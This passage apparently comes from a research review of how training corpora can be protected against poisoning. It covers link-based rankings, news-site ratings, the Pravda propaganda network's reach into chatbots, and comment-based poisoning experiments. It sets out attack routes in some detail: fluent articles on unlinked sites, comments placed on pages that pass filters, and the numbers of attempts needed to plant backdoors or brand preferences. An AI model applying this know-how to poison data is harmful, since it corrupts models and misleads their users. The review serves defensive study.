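Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, studied whether any formula could avoid this problem. A reputation function is sybilproof if nobody can gain by creating fake identities. It is symmetric if it uses only the pattern of links, so that renaming all the sites would not change their scores. According to *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026), Cheng and Friedman found that no symmetric reputation function is sybilproof, but some asymmetric ones are.

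Symmetry makes a ranking formula vulnerable to copying. Suppose an attacker duplicates the entire web, with a fake site for every real one and the same links among the fakes. A symmetric formula uses only the links, which are identical in both halves, so every fake, including the fake Wikipedia, gets the same score as its original.

*Improved Distortion and Spam Resistance for PageRank* (Farach-Colton, Goldberg and colleagues, 2018) uses this argument to prove that any ranking that does not start from a set of trusted sites has what the paper calls zero spam resistance. The proof assumes that an attacker can create sites and change their links for free but must pay to take over existing sites, and that the scores of all sites add up to 1. In a web made of two identical halves, one half must have a total score of at least 0.5. The attacker could own that half without having bought any existing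 sites.

Harmonic centrality and ordinary PageRank are both symmetric, so Cheng and Friedman's result applies to them, but this does not make every attack practical. Nobody is likely to copy the whole web to poison a model, and a smaller copy would produce lower scores. In an isolated group of *k* sites, no site can have a harmonic centrality above *k* − 1. The real web's size and the price of domain names limit such attacks, whereas the proof assumes that new sites cost nothing.

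An asymmetric ranking treats certain sites differently from the start. In personalised PageRank, for example, only one chosen site gets the minimum score, and every other site can score only through links that lead from there. If an attacker creates a million sites that no chain of links from the chosen site reaches, they all score zero.

Farach-Colton and colleagues measure spam resistance as the cost of the sites that an attacker takes over, divided by the total score that the attacker gains. Personalised PageRank does well on this measure because the attacker must acquire sites that already have a good score. Sites that the trusted site links to are especially profitable to buy, so someone would have to guard them closely. The ranking also exaggerates the importance of the trusted site and its neighbours. To reduce this distortion, the researchers calculate a separate ranking from each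 of several trusted sites, take each site's lowest score and rescale the results. With *k* trusted sites, this reduces spam resistance by at most a factor of about 3*k*.

A ranking needs to start from trusted sites, but that is not always enough. *MeritRank* describes an attack in which someone creates many fake identities and each gains as much reputation as the first. This attack would still work if Common Crawl counted only routes from trusted sites but kept harmonic centrality's formula, because a site with one good link could pass most of its score to each of any number of other sites.

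### TrustRank's hand-picked sites

TrustRank, which Gyöngyi and colleagues developed at Stanford and Yahoo, applies personalised PageRank with many trusted sites instead of one. It relies on the observation that good sites seldom link to spam. People choose some good sites, called seeds, and software spreads trust from them along links. At every step, each site divides 85% of its trust among the sites it links to.

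The team tested the method on the 31 million sites that the search engine AltaVista had indexed by August 2003. To find useful seeds, they ran PageRank with all the links reversed, which ranks sites higher if they lead to many others. Spam sites dominated the top of this list because spammers had copied the Open Directory, a large public catalogue of websites. The team removed sites missing from the major web directories, which cut the top 25,000 to about 7,900. They then examined the top 1,250 by hand and kept 178 as seeds. Each seed had to belong to an identifiable organisation, such as a university, government body or company.

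To evaluate the result, they sorted all sites by PageRank and divided them into 20 groups, each with 5% of the total score. The top group had 86 sites and the bottom one had 5 million. They drew 50 sites from each group and judged them by hand. Of the 748 sites they could use, 135 were spam.

Almost 20% of the sites in the second-highest PageRank group were spam, and the share was 50% in the ninth and tenth groups. When the team ranked the sites by TrustRank instead and divided them into groups of the same sizes, the top five groups contained virtually no spam. Spam sites from the second PageRank group fell by seven groups on average.

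TrustRank was less effective as a filter for the whole web. Keeping only the top ten groups would have raised the share of good sites in the sample from 82% to 86%, but it would also have removed 45% of the good sites and let through about 55 of the 135 spam sites. More than 13 million of the 31 million sites had no incoming links from other sites. These received zero trust unless they were seeds, so the method could not distinguish a good new site from a bad one. A search engine can tolerate this because few people look that far down the results, but a corpus builder would lose those sites completely.

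The first author made all the judgements after watching professional spam reviewers, and the team acknowledges the risk of bias. The team was also looking for sites that tried to deceive search engines, but a poisoned site could avoid those tricks and look like any other small site.

TrustRank limits the benefit of one good link. Suppose a trusted hub has 500 outgoing links, one of which leads to an attacker's link farm. The farm receives 0.17% of the hub's trust. Even if its sites circulate this trust among themselves, their combined total cannot exceed about 1.1% of the hub's trust, however many sites the attacker adds. With harmonic centrality, each of 1,000 such sites could get nearly half of the hub's score.

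The attacker can instead collect more links. Gyöngyi and colleagues note that spammers post links on unmoderated message boards and create "honey pots", useful pages (such as copies of software manuals) that attract honest links and contain hidden links to spam. Related methods for detecting fake accounts, such as SybilGuard and SybilRank, assume that few links lead from honest users to fake ones, according to *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*. That assumption is doubtful for the web, where many honest sites let strangers add links.

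The ranking also depends heavily on the choice of seeds. Universities and government bodies are unlikely to turn into spam sites, but as seeds they probably link more often to other institutions than to hobby sites or small forums, which would then receive little trust. A developer would need seeds in every language and subject that the corpus should cover.

### Whether links lead to useful text

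A ranking that resisted manipulation could still be a poor way to choose training data. In *CRAW4LLM*, Yu, Liu and Xiong (2025) simulated several crawlers on a collection of 900 million English web pages. One prioritized pages with many incoming links, as a stand-in for PageRank, another chose pages at random, and a third prioritized pages that a quality classifier rated as good training data. The team trained a 411-million-parameter model on each crawler's 20 million pages.

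The model trained on heavily linked pages scored 0.156 on a scale where random guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. The model trained on random pages scored 0.175, and the one trained on pages chosen by the classifier scored 0.213. The number of links to a page had little relation to the classifier's rating.

These results give developers a reason to replace link-based crawling with content-based crawling. But an attacker whose pages passed the classifier would no longer need links from central sites. The study did not test harmonic centrality itself.

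### WebGraphMix

*Hubs or Fringes* (Badoni, Chen and Wang, June 2026) tested whether a site's position in the web's network of links could help developers choose pages after a crawl. Its method, WebGraphMix, uses a Common Crawl map of 13.9 million hosts and 439.6 million links, and gives each document the score of its host. The team discarded the documents whose hosts were missing from the map, about 5% of the total.

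The main score was betweenness centrality, which measures how often a host is on the shortest route between two others. The team also tried Katz centrality, which counts all routes into a host and gives longer ones less weight. For a comparison with PageRank, they used eigenvector centrality, a related measure that takes less computation. Betweenness took less than six hours to compute on four processors, and Katz took less than three hours on one.

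The team trained models of 412 million parameters on about 8.2 billion tokens and models of 1.4 billion parameters on about 28 billion. They evaluated each model on 23 tasks, including science questions, reading comprehension and logic puzzles. The table gives the average accuracy of the larger models.

| How the team chose the documents | Average over 23 tasks (%) |
|---|---|
| At random | 39.8 |
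| Highest "PageRank" (eigenvector centrality) | 39.6 |
| Central hosts only, by betweenness | 39.4 |
| Central hosts only, by Katz | 39.2 |
| Peripheral hosts only, by betweenness | 40.0 |
| Peripheral hosts only, by Katz | 40.5 |
| Half central and half peripheral, by betweenness | 41.4 |
| Best quality scores, without link data | 42.3 |
| Half central and half peripheral, with quality scores | 43.8 |

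Models trained only on central hosts scored lower on average than models trained on randomly chosen documents. With Katz centrality, scores fell by 2.4 percentage points for comprehension, 1.2 for commonsense and 0.8 for language understanding, but rose by 0.2 for knowledge and 1.4 for symbolic reasoning. With betweenness, symbolic reasoning rose by 0.9 points and every other category fell by 0.3 to 0.8. Small models lost more on average, 1.4 points with betweenness and 1.3 with Katz.

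The team argues that a model needs both central hosts, which teach general patterns, and peripheral hosts, which contain specialised knowledge. The evidence is suggestive but not strong. The half-and-half mix was the best of six mixtures they tried on the same tasks, and other ratios scored between 39.5 and 41.0. Three tasks account for more than half of its 1.6-point gain over random selection. On one of them, a five-choice commonsense test, accuracy rose from 24.1% to 31.8%, while guessing would give about 20%. Among the small models, the same mix scored 31.5, a point below random selection.

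The best result, 43.8, came from combining link data with a classifier that rates each document's text. This was slightly above the 43.4 from WebOrganizer+, which mixes pages by topic and format and also uses quality scores. WebOrganizer+ required 512 small trial models to find a good mixture. It is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from centrality, because the printed formula would barely distinguish between most hosts. It converts a score *s* to exp(*s* − the highest score). Facebook has the highest betweenness, 0.198, and nearly every other host is close to zero, so almost all hosts would get about 0.82. Unless the team rescaled the scores first, the quality rating would determine most of the selection.

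WebGraphMix measures how useful documents are for training, not whether a selection method resists poisoning. The team added no poisoned documents, and none of the 23 tasks would reveal a backdoor. The study does estimate that accepting only central sites would lower the larger models' scores by 0.4 to 0.6 points on average, and by more in comprehension. Some developers might accept that loss in return for real protection.

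The most useful mixture could make poisoning easier. A new site with no incoming links has a betweenness of zero, because no route can pass through it, so it would belong to the peripheral group that supplies half of the training data. In the version with quality scores, the team chose peripheral documents by dividing centrality by quality and taking the lowest results. An attacker could do well under this rule by publishing a fluent, helpful-looking article on a site that nobody links to. The host would have to appear in Common Crawl's map, but a single outgoing link on a crawled page is enough for that.

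Using only central sites would not keep an attacker's text out, because the hosts with the highest betweenness include Facebook, YouTube, LinkedIn and Wikipedia, where members of the public write much of the text.

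## Sites rated by people, and the Pravda network

A link-based ranking counts a link the same whether its author is recommending a site or warning against it, but a person who reads the site can judge it directly. Several organisations pay journalists or fact-checkers to rate news sites, and a developer could use their scores as trust weights.

### How raters score a site

NewsGuard, a company that two journalists founded in 2018, scores news sites from 0 to 100. Its *Website Rating Process and Criteria* sets out nine criteria, last updated in April 2026. A site gets either all the points for a criterion or none.

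| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not publish a significant amount of false or egregiously misleading content | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Corrects its errors | 12.5 |
| Separates news from opinion | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses its ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising | 7.5 |
| Names the people in charge | 5 |
| Names its authors, with contact or biographical details | 5 |

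A NewsGuard analyst with training as a journalist examines the site, drafts an assessment, and contacts the publisher if the site seems likely to fail a criterion. Editors, including the company's co-chief executives, review every rating before publication. NewsGuard calls a site unreliable if it scores below 60. A site that failed only the first two criteria would score exactly 60, although a site that publishes serious falsehoods would usually lose the points for corrections too.

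An attacker could earn many of these points easily. The last four criteria, worth 25 points, mostly concern what a site discloses about itself, and a site without advertising gets the advertising points automatically. A site less than a year old can pass the corrections criterion without publishing a correction, as long as the analyst finds no clearly false claims. The analyst might discover that the named editor does not exist. But a poisoned document can consist of accurate text and a trigger phrase, neither of which a fact-checker would mark as false.

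According to NewsGuard's *Updates to Ratings*, the company reviews its ratings regularly, and immediately if a site's ownership changes or the site launches a new domain with the same content. Reviewing a site when its ownership changes would help against attackers who buy established domains, if NewsGuard learns of the sale. Publishers can ask for a new review or submit a complaint, which NewsGuard publishes. Nieman Lab reports that the company withdrew two findings against the *Daily Mail*'s website after one of its executives objected. Nearly a quarter of rated sites have changed at least one practice to get a higher score.

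### How far the raters agree

*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of ratings that together cover 11,520 domains. NewsGuard's was the largest, with 8,178. Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent website, had rated 3,216 for accuracy and political bias. Ad Fontes Media, which gives each article to at least three analysts with a balance of left, right and centre views, had rated 283. The smallest set came from eight professional fact-checkers, who had rated 60.

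The team measured agreement by correlation, where 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. Correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.32 to 0.86. Raters differed more in how often they gave low scores. Of the domains the fact-checkers rated, 80% scored below 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 29% of those Ad Fontes rated. Much of that gap is probably due to which sites each group chose to rate.

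To get one score per domain, Lin and colleagues used machine learning to fill in missing ratings, then calculated the single scale that best summarised the full set. This scale accounts for 68% of the variation in the ratings. Reuters scores 1.00, the *New York Times* 0.86, Fox News 0.53 and Infowars 0.05.

The raters do agree, but somewhat less than it appears. One of the six sets, the Iffy index, consists of sites that Media Bias/Fact Check had already rated poorly, so those two are not independent. The team also produced several versions of the filled-in data and kept the one in which the raters agreed most. The original ratings are therefore better evidence, and they include some sharp disagreements. For example, Media Bias/Fact Check's rating of the left-wing site Common Dreams converts to 0.75, while the fact-checkers gave it 0.03.

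### Domains that nobody has rated

The 11,520 rated domains make up only about one in 8,000 to one in 14,000 of the domains in Common Crawl's link maps, depending on the release, though they probably have more pages than most.

Coverage is much better for the news that people see. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) found ratings for 71.5% of the news domains that AI search tools cited, and the rated domains received 80.8% of the citations. *Auditing Google's Search Algorithm* (2024) found ratings for 40.9% of the British and American sources in its sample of Google results. It left most Brazilian sources out of this analysis because they had no ratings.

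A developer has to decide how to treat the unrated domains. Excluding them would remove more than 99.98% of the domains in the crawl, including nearly every recipe site, forum and personal blog. Treating them as average would give an attacker's new site the same weight as an honest small one. Lin and colleagues faced a similar choice with the Iffy index, which lists only unreliable sites. They gave every unlisted domain a perfect score on that measure, including whatdoesitmean.com, which the fact-checkers had scored at 0.

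The remaining option is to predict the missing ratings. *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* (2026) uses the combined scores from Lin and colleagues to train software that sorts domains into unreliable, questionable and reliable. *Classification of worldwide news articles by perceived quality, 2018-2024* (2025) applies each site's score to all its articles and trains software to distinguish articles from high-rated and low-rated sites by their text. An attacker could imitate the style of a well-rated newspaper, or collect the connections that count in a site's favour under a network-based method. Site scores are also unreliable labels for single articles, because poor sites often republish accurate stories from agencies such as the Associated Press.

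### URL blocklists

A blocklist removes named sites and keeps everything else. The lists behind Olmo 3 and CuraWeb mainly target spam and pornography. Tilde, a Latvian language technology company, also used a blocklist to filter out propaganda when it built a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages.

In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) examined the 300 most frequent domains in each language for unsafe or poor content. They removed sites on public lists or their own lists, domains with pornographic keywords, and sources with more than four subdomains, which were usually spam. They also used lists of sites restricted in the EU for spreading propaganda, including those restricted by Latvia's media regulator.

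The remaining Russian text contained strongly anti-Ukrainian material, so the team used software to sort the text into 200 topics and deleted the topics whose keywords related to geopolitics, history, war and LGBT issues. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents, presumably including some honest reporting and history.

A new attacker site would pass the list-based steps. A blocklist can exclude a site only after someone has noticed it, judged it and published its address, and the developer has started using the updated list. A review of each language's 300 most frequent domains would probably miss a site with 250 poisoned pages.

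### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in bulk, had been publishing for months before anyone exposed it. *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026), by CheckFirst, a Finnish company that monitors the network, covers articles from June 2023 onwards. The French agency VIGINUM publicly identified the network in February 2024 and linked it to TigerWeb, an IT company in occupied Crimea. The EU imposed sanctions on TigerWeb in July 2025, but the sites kept publishing.

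By 28 October 2026, CheckFirst had collected 15,046,455 articles from 88 Pravda network websites in 47 languages, and the network was adding about 18,000 a day. It copies posts from Telegram channels, Russian state media such as TASS and RIA Novosti, and official websites, and produces no original content.

NewsGuard counts nearly 300 active sites. The difference may come from how each organisation counts subdomains such as france.news-pravda.com. A developer who blocks all of news-pravda.com also removes its subdomains, but the network's operators could register another domain.

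The Pravda network's pages still entered Common Crawl after the network was exposed. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), found 37 articles from the English-language site in Common Crawl in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The site publishes a sitemap that makes its pages easy to find, and DFRLab suspects that the crawler had begun to treat the domain as more valuable.

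Developers also need to identify the network correctly. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents for 306 domains associated with the network and reported almost 2 million matches for 2024 alone. But the matches began in 2013, a decade before the earliest articles in CheckFirst's data, and two-thirds were in Ukrainian or Slovak. Ukraine and Slovakia both have established newspapers with "Pravda" (truth) in their names, so the domain list probably included honest publications. By Brandizzi's own analysis, only 2.68% of the documents were hardcore propaganda.

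Brandizzi also found the domains 15 times as often in the high-quality part of Nemotron, a training dataset from Nvidia, as in the low-quality part. The difference could mean that propaganda passes quality filters, but it could also arise if many of the matches were ordinary newspaper articles.

### What chatbots repeat

Propaganda can reach a chatbot's answer through the model's training data or through a live web search. Most audits test chatbots that can search, so they cannot fully separate these two routes, although a cited link is good evidence of a search.

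The debate began with Sadeghi and Blachez's (2025) audit for NewsGuard, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* breaks down the audit's results more fully. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* reports much lower figures from tests a month later. In May 2026, NewsGuard published a new audit of Anthropic's chatbot, *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem*, by Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026). Two more studies followed in July. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a joint test with NewsGuard, and InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) summarises a study by the British think tank Demos.

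| Audit | Questions | Chatbots or models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 15 false claims from the Pravda network | 10 leading chatbots | 33.5% of answers repeated the claim, 48.2% debunked it, 18.2% were inconclusive |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | 13 prompts, 416 answers | ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-2 | 5% supported a false claim, 8% cited a Pravda site |
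| Marchl and colleagues, April 2026 | 10 pro-Kremlin claims, 3 prompts each | Free version of Claude | Repeated the claim on 3 of 20 typical prompts and 2 of 10 malicious ones |
| NPR, July 2026 | 15 Russian, Chinese and Iranian claims, 2 questions each | ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok, Claude | About three-quarters debunked |
| Demos, July 2026, from InternetUA | Claims from a sanctioned Russian foundation outside the Pravda network, 3,000 answers | 5 models | About one in six supported or amplified the claim, 52% debunked it |

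The first two audits differ largely because of their prompts. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* used five prompts from NewsGuard, three about widely debunked claims, and five about details that appeared only in Pravda stories. All 34 answers that cited a Pravda site came from the NewsGuard prompts or the prompts about Pravda-only details. The study also criticises NewsGuard for not publishing its full prompts and for counting some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation as if they had repeated it.

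Pravda links explain few of the errors in that study. Gemini produced 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, but Copilot produced almost all the Pravda citations. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a falsehood. The other errors could have come from other websites, training data or hallucination.

The study attributes the citations to data voids, topics on which few good sources exist. If a user asks about an obscure event that only Pravda sites describe, a search returns those sites. Chatbots do better on well-covered events. When NewsGuard asked the leading ones about the Bucha massacre, all except DeepSeek correctly identified it as a Russian atrocity, according to Lawfare.

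Data voids and "LLM grooming", the deliberate flooding of the web to influence models, are compatible explanations, although the study presents them as alternatives. Flooding should work best where there are few other sources, and someone who invents an event creates a topic that no reliable source has covered. The study acknowledges that some voids may be artificial. Its evidence suggests that ordinary users seldom see Pravda material, but does not rule out that the network intends to influence chatbots.

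The 2026 audits do not show how common the problem is. Marchl and colleagues describe a sharp deterioration from seven earlier audits, in which Claude cited Russian state-affiliated sources on only 4% of similar prompts. In one 2026 answer, Claude confirmed a false report that 450 Ukrainians die each month crossing the Tisza river, and cited a Pravda site. But with only 20 typical prompts, a single answer changes the rate by five percentage points.

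NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it was clear throughout, so the remaining quarter includes muddled answers. NPR compared chatbots with search engines only on complete failures to challenge a falsehood. Chatbots failed this way less often than the first page of ordinary search results, and the AI summaries above search results failed this way most often. Google objected that the test questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers still gave useful context. Claude's answers cited state-aligned sources more often when they failed to debunk a claim than when they succeeded.

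A company can stop its chatbot from retrieving Pravda pages by blocking the domains, without changing the model, but text the model learned in training is harder to remove.

### Evidence from training data

DFRLab tested whether propaganda in Common Crawl had reached a model's training data. Its researchers gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening sentence of an article and checked whether the model continued with the original words.

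| Material | What Common Crawl held | What the model reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Article on "biolabs" in Ukraine by RT, a Russian state broadcaster | At least 17 captures in 2023 | Nearly the whole article |
| Reliable Russian News, a site in Russia's Doppelgänger campaign | Nearly 10,000 pages | Nothing |
| Articles from Glassbridge, a pro-China network | Pages without article text, in the samples checked | Nothing |
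| Press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN | Readable text | Nearly the whole release |

The Glassbridge pages load their articles with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's crawler does not run. The failure of Reliable Russian News suggests that Meta's filters or deduplication removed the pages, or that the model saw them too rarely to memorise. The one Russian article that the model reproduced came from RT, which would have been on almost any list of unreliable sources, so a source filter could have caught it.

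These tests cannot show whether models have learned from the Pravda network, because Llama's training data ended in December 2023, before most of the network's articles existed. DFRLab cites a study in which 250 documents were enough to poison a model, but that experiment used a trigger that appeared nowhere else in the data, whereas many accurate articles would counter a false claim about Ukraine. DFRLab also states that only full retraining can remove poisoned content, but in the 250-document study, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

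There is better evidence that large amounts of propaganda can change a model's answers. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Waight and colleagues (2026) continued training models on Chinese state-coordinated media. The models' answers became more favourable to the Chinese government.

Li and colleagues extracted 118 million state media articles from the FineWeb corpora using State Media Monitor, a database that rates outlets by ownership, funding and editorial control. Among English state media pages, the share from outlets under government control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The share rose in 2016 because there were more pages from controlled outlets. The sharp rise after mid-2024 probably came from independent broadcasters opting out of web crawls. A developer who wanted to give reliable broadcasters more weight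 would therefore have fewer of their recent pages to use.

### Who should do the rating

Developers who use these ratings also take on a dispute about whether they are fair. According to InfluenceWatch, several critics on the American right accuse NewsGuard of bias against conservative outlets, which the company denies. In November 2024 Brendan Carr, a member of the US Federal Communications Commission who became its chairman two months later, wrote to Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Microsoft to ask about their work with NewsGuard.

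NewsGuard replies that its criteria are apolitical, because there is no liberal or conservative way to publish corrections. It also says that it names the writers and editors of each assessment and includes the publisher's response.

*Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) compared the combined scores from Lin and colleagues with the politics of each site's audience, and found that sites with more conservative audiences tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.35). Political leaning accounts for about 12% of the variation in scores on this measure. The correlation alone does not establish whether the raters are biased or the sites differ in accuracy. Left-wing sites can also score low. Raw Story, for example, scores 0.46, below Fox News. Combining several raters reduces the influence of any one organisation's bias, but Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a bias shared by all the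 raters would remain.

Ratings of state control can change abruptly too. In 2025 State Media Monitor reclassified the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, from independent to controlled. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 ratings to all years, so about 9 million English pages that would have counted as independent a year earlier now count as controlled. With the 2022 ratings, the controlled share would have risen from 33% to 82%.

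Removing controlled outlets would also delete a far larger share of the text in some languages than in others. State media supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb2, and 58.5% of those state media pages come from controlled outlets, so removing them would delete about a tenth of the Uyghur pages.

NewsGuard's ratings are also proprietary, which makes them difficult for builders of open corpora to use. The company let Lin and colleagues publish only five examples and required them to leave its ratings out of their combined score.

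### Language models as raters

A language model could rate far more sites than human analysts can. In 2023 Yang and Menczer asked ChatGPT to rate the credibility of news outlets and found a correlation of 0.54 with expert ratings. This is towards the lower end of the range that Lin and colleagues found between human raters.

Chatbots do not always use such knowledge when they answer questions. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, 30 answers cited Pravda sites without using them to support a falsehood, but only one explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation. About a third of the 30 presented the sites among conflicting reports. In NPR's test, by contrast, ChatGPT warned that figures for a Taiwanese petition seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts.

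A model can recognise RT because people have written about RT for years. A site that opened last week has no such record, so the model would have to judge it by the site's own pages, which an attacker writes, or by search results, which an attacker can add to.

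## Attacker text on trusted sites through comments and Wikipedia edits

An attacker who expects developers to distrust a new site can post on an established one instead. Newspapers let readers comment on articles, blogs let visitors reply to posts, and Wikipedia lets the public edit its pages. These comments, replies and edits are third-party text, meaning that someone other than the site's owner wrote them.

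A developer who uses NewsGuard's ratings or harmonic centrality to give a newspaper's pages extra weight also gives that weight to the comments on them, because neither measure reflects who wrote the comments.

### From a comment to a corpus

Graf and colleagues estimated the inclusion probability of comments, which is the chance that a text an attacker tries to place on the web ends up in a finished training corpus. They assumed that the attacker is an ordinary visitor who does not know which pages a crawler will fetch and cannot access the developer's systems. Their method, HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities:

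P(included) = P(page accepts the text) × P(text survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

The second and third probabilities apply only to pages that passed the step before.

The team scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 archive for traces of comment software and found them on 3.4%. They replaced the comments in stored copies of the pages with their own questions and answers, which averaged 37.5 words, and posted nothing on real sites. They then extracted the text with Resiliparse and applied the filters that Ai2 used for Dolma 3, the corpus used to train Olmo 3.

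| Step | Share that passes | Share of all pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| Page passes English filters | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| Page passes quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of pages, so the inclusion probability is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, with no explanation for the difference.

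If an attacker needs *n* documents in the corpus and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the expected number of attempts is *n*/*p*. For the 250 documents that were enough to plant a backdoor in the earlier experiment, that is 250/0.0013, or about 190,000 pages. Most of those pages have no comments, so the attacker would post only about 6,500 times. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting.

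However, this calculation combines two experiments that used very different texts. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, much of it gibberish, whereas a 37.5-word comment has roughly 50 tokens. If the amount of poisoned text matters as well as the number of documents, an attacker would need about 8,400 comments to match the 250 documents, and would have to try about 6.5 million pages. The 5.5% survival rate is also for fluent questions and answers, and gibberish might survive less often.

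Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3 (0.067%). The comparison is loose because the first figure is a share of crawled pages and the second is a share of the finished collection. An attacker would also have to try all of the more than two billion pages in a crawl to reach 0.13%.

The filters seem to respond mainly to the page around a comment. They passed 7.2% of pages with their original comments, and replacing those comments with poisoned ones had no significant effect. Having a language model revise the poisoned text over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, did not significantly improve survival. An attacker therefore gains little from careful wording and more from choosing a page that would pass anyway.

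### What the poisoned text did to models

To test whether such text affects a model, the team wrote questions and answers that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, and Pfizer over Moderna. They pretrained models of five sizes on web text from Dolma 3, with this material making up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. They then tuned the models on clean examples of instructions and conversations.

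For each pair of rivals, the team tested the models on 20 questions and answers held back from training. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to the answer favouring the attacker's choice than to the same answer with the names swapped. A model with no preference would score 50%, and the clean models scored between 51% and 57%. The table gives the percentage-point change from a clean model of the same size, averaged over the three pairs.

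| Parameters | Before tuning: 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | After tuning: 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

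Before tuning, the highest poisoning rate shifted every model by about 19 to 21 points. At the lowest rate, larger models shifted more. The team trained every model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at the same rate, larger models' training data contained more poisoned text.

The amount of poisoned text seems to matter more than the poisoning rate. The smallest model, at a rate of 0.1%, was trained on about 2.6 million poisoned tokens and shifted by 18.6 points. The 709-million-parameter model, at 0.01%, was trained on about 2.8 million and shifted by 17.6 points. This fits the earlier finding that the number of poisoned documents predicts success better than their share of the corpus.

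The amounts are still large for someone posting comments. Even at the lowest rate, the largest model was trained on about 520,000 tokens of poisoned text, or roughly 10,000 comments. With an inclusion probability of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 8 million pages to place that many.

Instruction tuning removed much of the effect, especially in larger models. At the highest rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift and the two largest kept less than 15%. The largest model's remaining shift was two or three points at every rate, which is hard to distinguish from noise with so few test questions. A format without question-and-answer labels, the one most like an ordinary comment, shifted the largest model by 18.2 points before tuning and by −0.3 afterwards at the highest rate.

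This decline is reassuring for mild preferences of this kind, but it may not apply to other attacks. In the agent experiment by Hu, Hu and colleagues, a hidden command survived clean post-training in a 4-billion-parameter model.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this on about 300 pages for each of four kinds of poison. Gibberish survived on only 1.2% of pages and instructions to repeat the prompt on 1.0%. Harmful answers survived on 70.0%, but the trigger meant to activate them survived on 6.7%. Claims that one company is better than another survived on 65.3%. Rewriting is therefore a promising defence against triggers but weak against false or biased claims.

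### Why advertisements did not work

Advertising networks also place outsiders' text on respected sites, often without the site owner approving each advertisement. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl. About 93% were empty placeholders, because the advertisements load through JavaScript, which Common Crawl's crawler does not run. Nearly all the rest were unidentifiable fragments, and they found no text advertisements.

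They then loaded 10,000 of the pages in a browser that runs JavaScript. Three-quarters of the slots now held an advertisement in a separate frame, whose contents do not become part of the page's text. Another 5.6% contained text on the page itself, but all the text the team inspected was Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray code.

The study did not cover sponsored articles, affiliate links or advertisements that a site's owner places directly. These may well appear in the page's text, although the owner usually has some control over them.

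### Simulated comments and a single pipeline

Common Crawl's stored pages show whether a site has comments but not whether it would accept a new one. Comments on an old article may be closed, and a moderator or spam filter may remove a post before the crawler arrives. The 3.4% figure therefore probably overstates how often posting would succeed. The team posted comments on their own test installations of WordPress, the blogging software behind 85% of comment pages, but these had default settings.

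Many sites also require an account. In a separate, larger count of 372,883 comment pages, the team found that 84,429 (23%) accepted comments without one. An attacker who used only those pages would need to try about 830,000 pages instead of 190,000 to place 250 comments, assuming the same rate of survival through extraction and filtering. But accounts are often free, so the lower figure may be closer for an attacker who registers.

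The results might also differ with another text extractor. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner et al., 2026) ran three extractors on the same crawled pages and applied the same filters to the output. Of the pages that passed the filters with at least one extractor, only 39% passed with more than one. Keeping every page that passed with any of the three increased the amount of text by up to 71%, so developers have a reason to combine extractors. Doing so would probably also give a poisoned comment more chances to be included.

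Resiliparse may be more permissive than most extractors. In *WCXB* (2026), a benchmark for text extractors, it kept 22.8% of the unwanted passages, compared with 6.6% for Trafilatura, the extractor used for FineWeb. Trafilatura's designers treat comments as content worth keeping, though, so it does not necessarily remove more of them. Nobody seems to have repeated the inclusion estimate with Trafilatura or jusText, which Nvidia used for Nemotron-CC.

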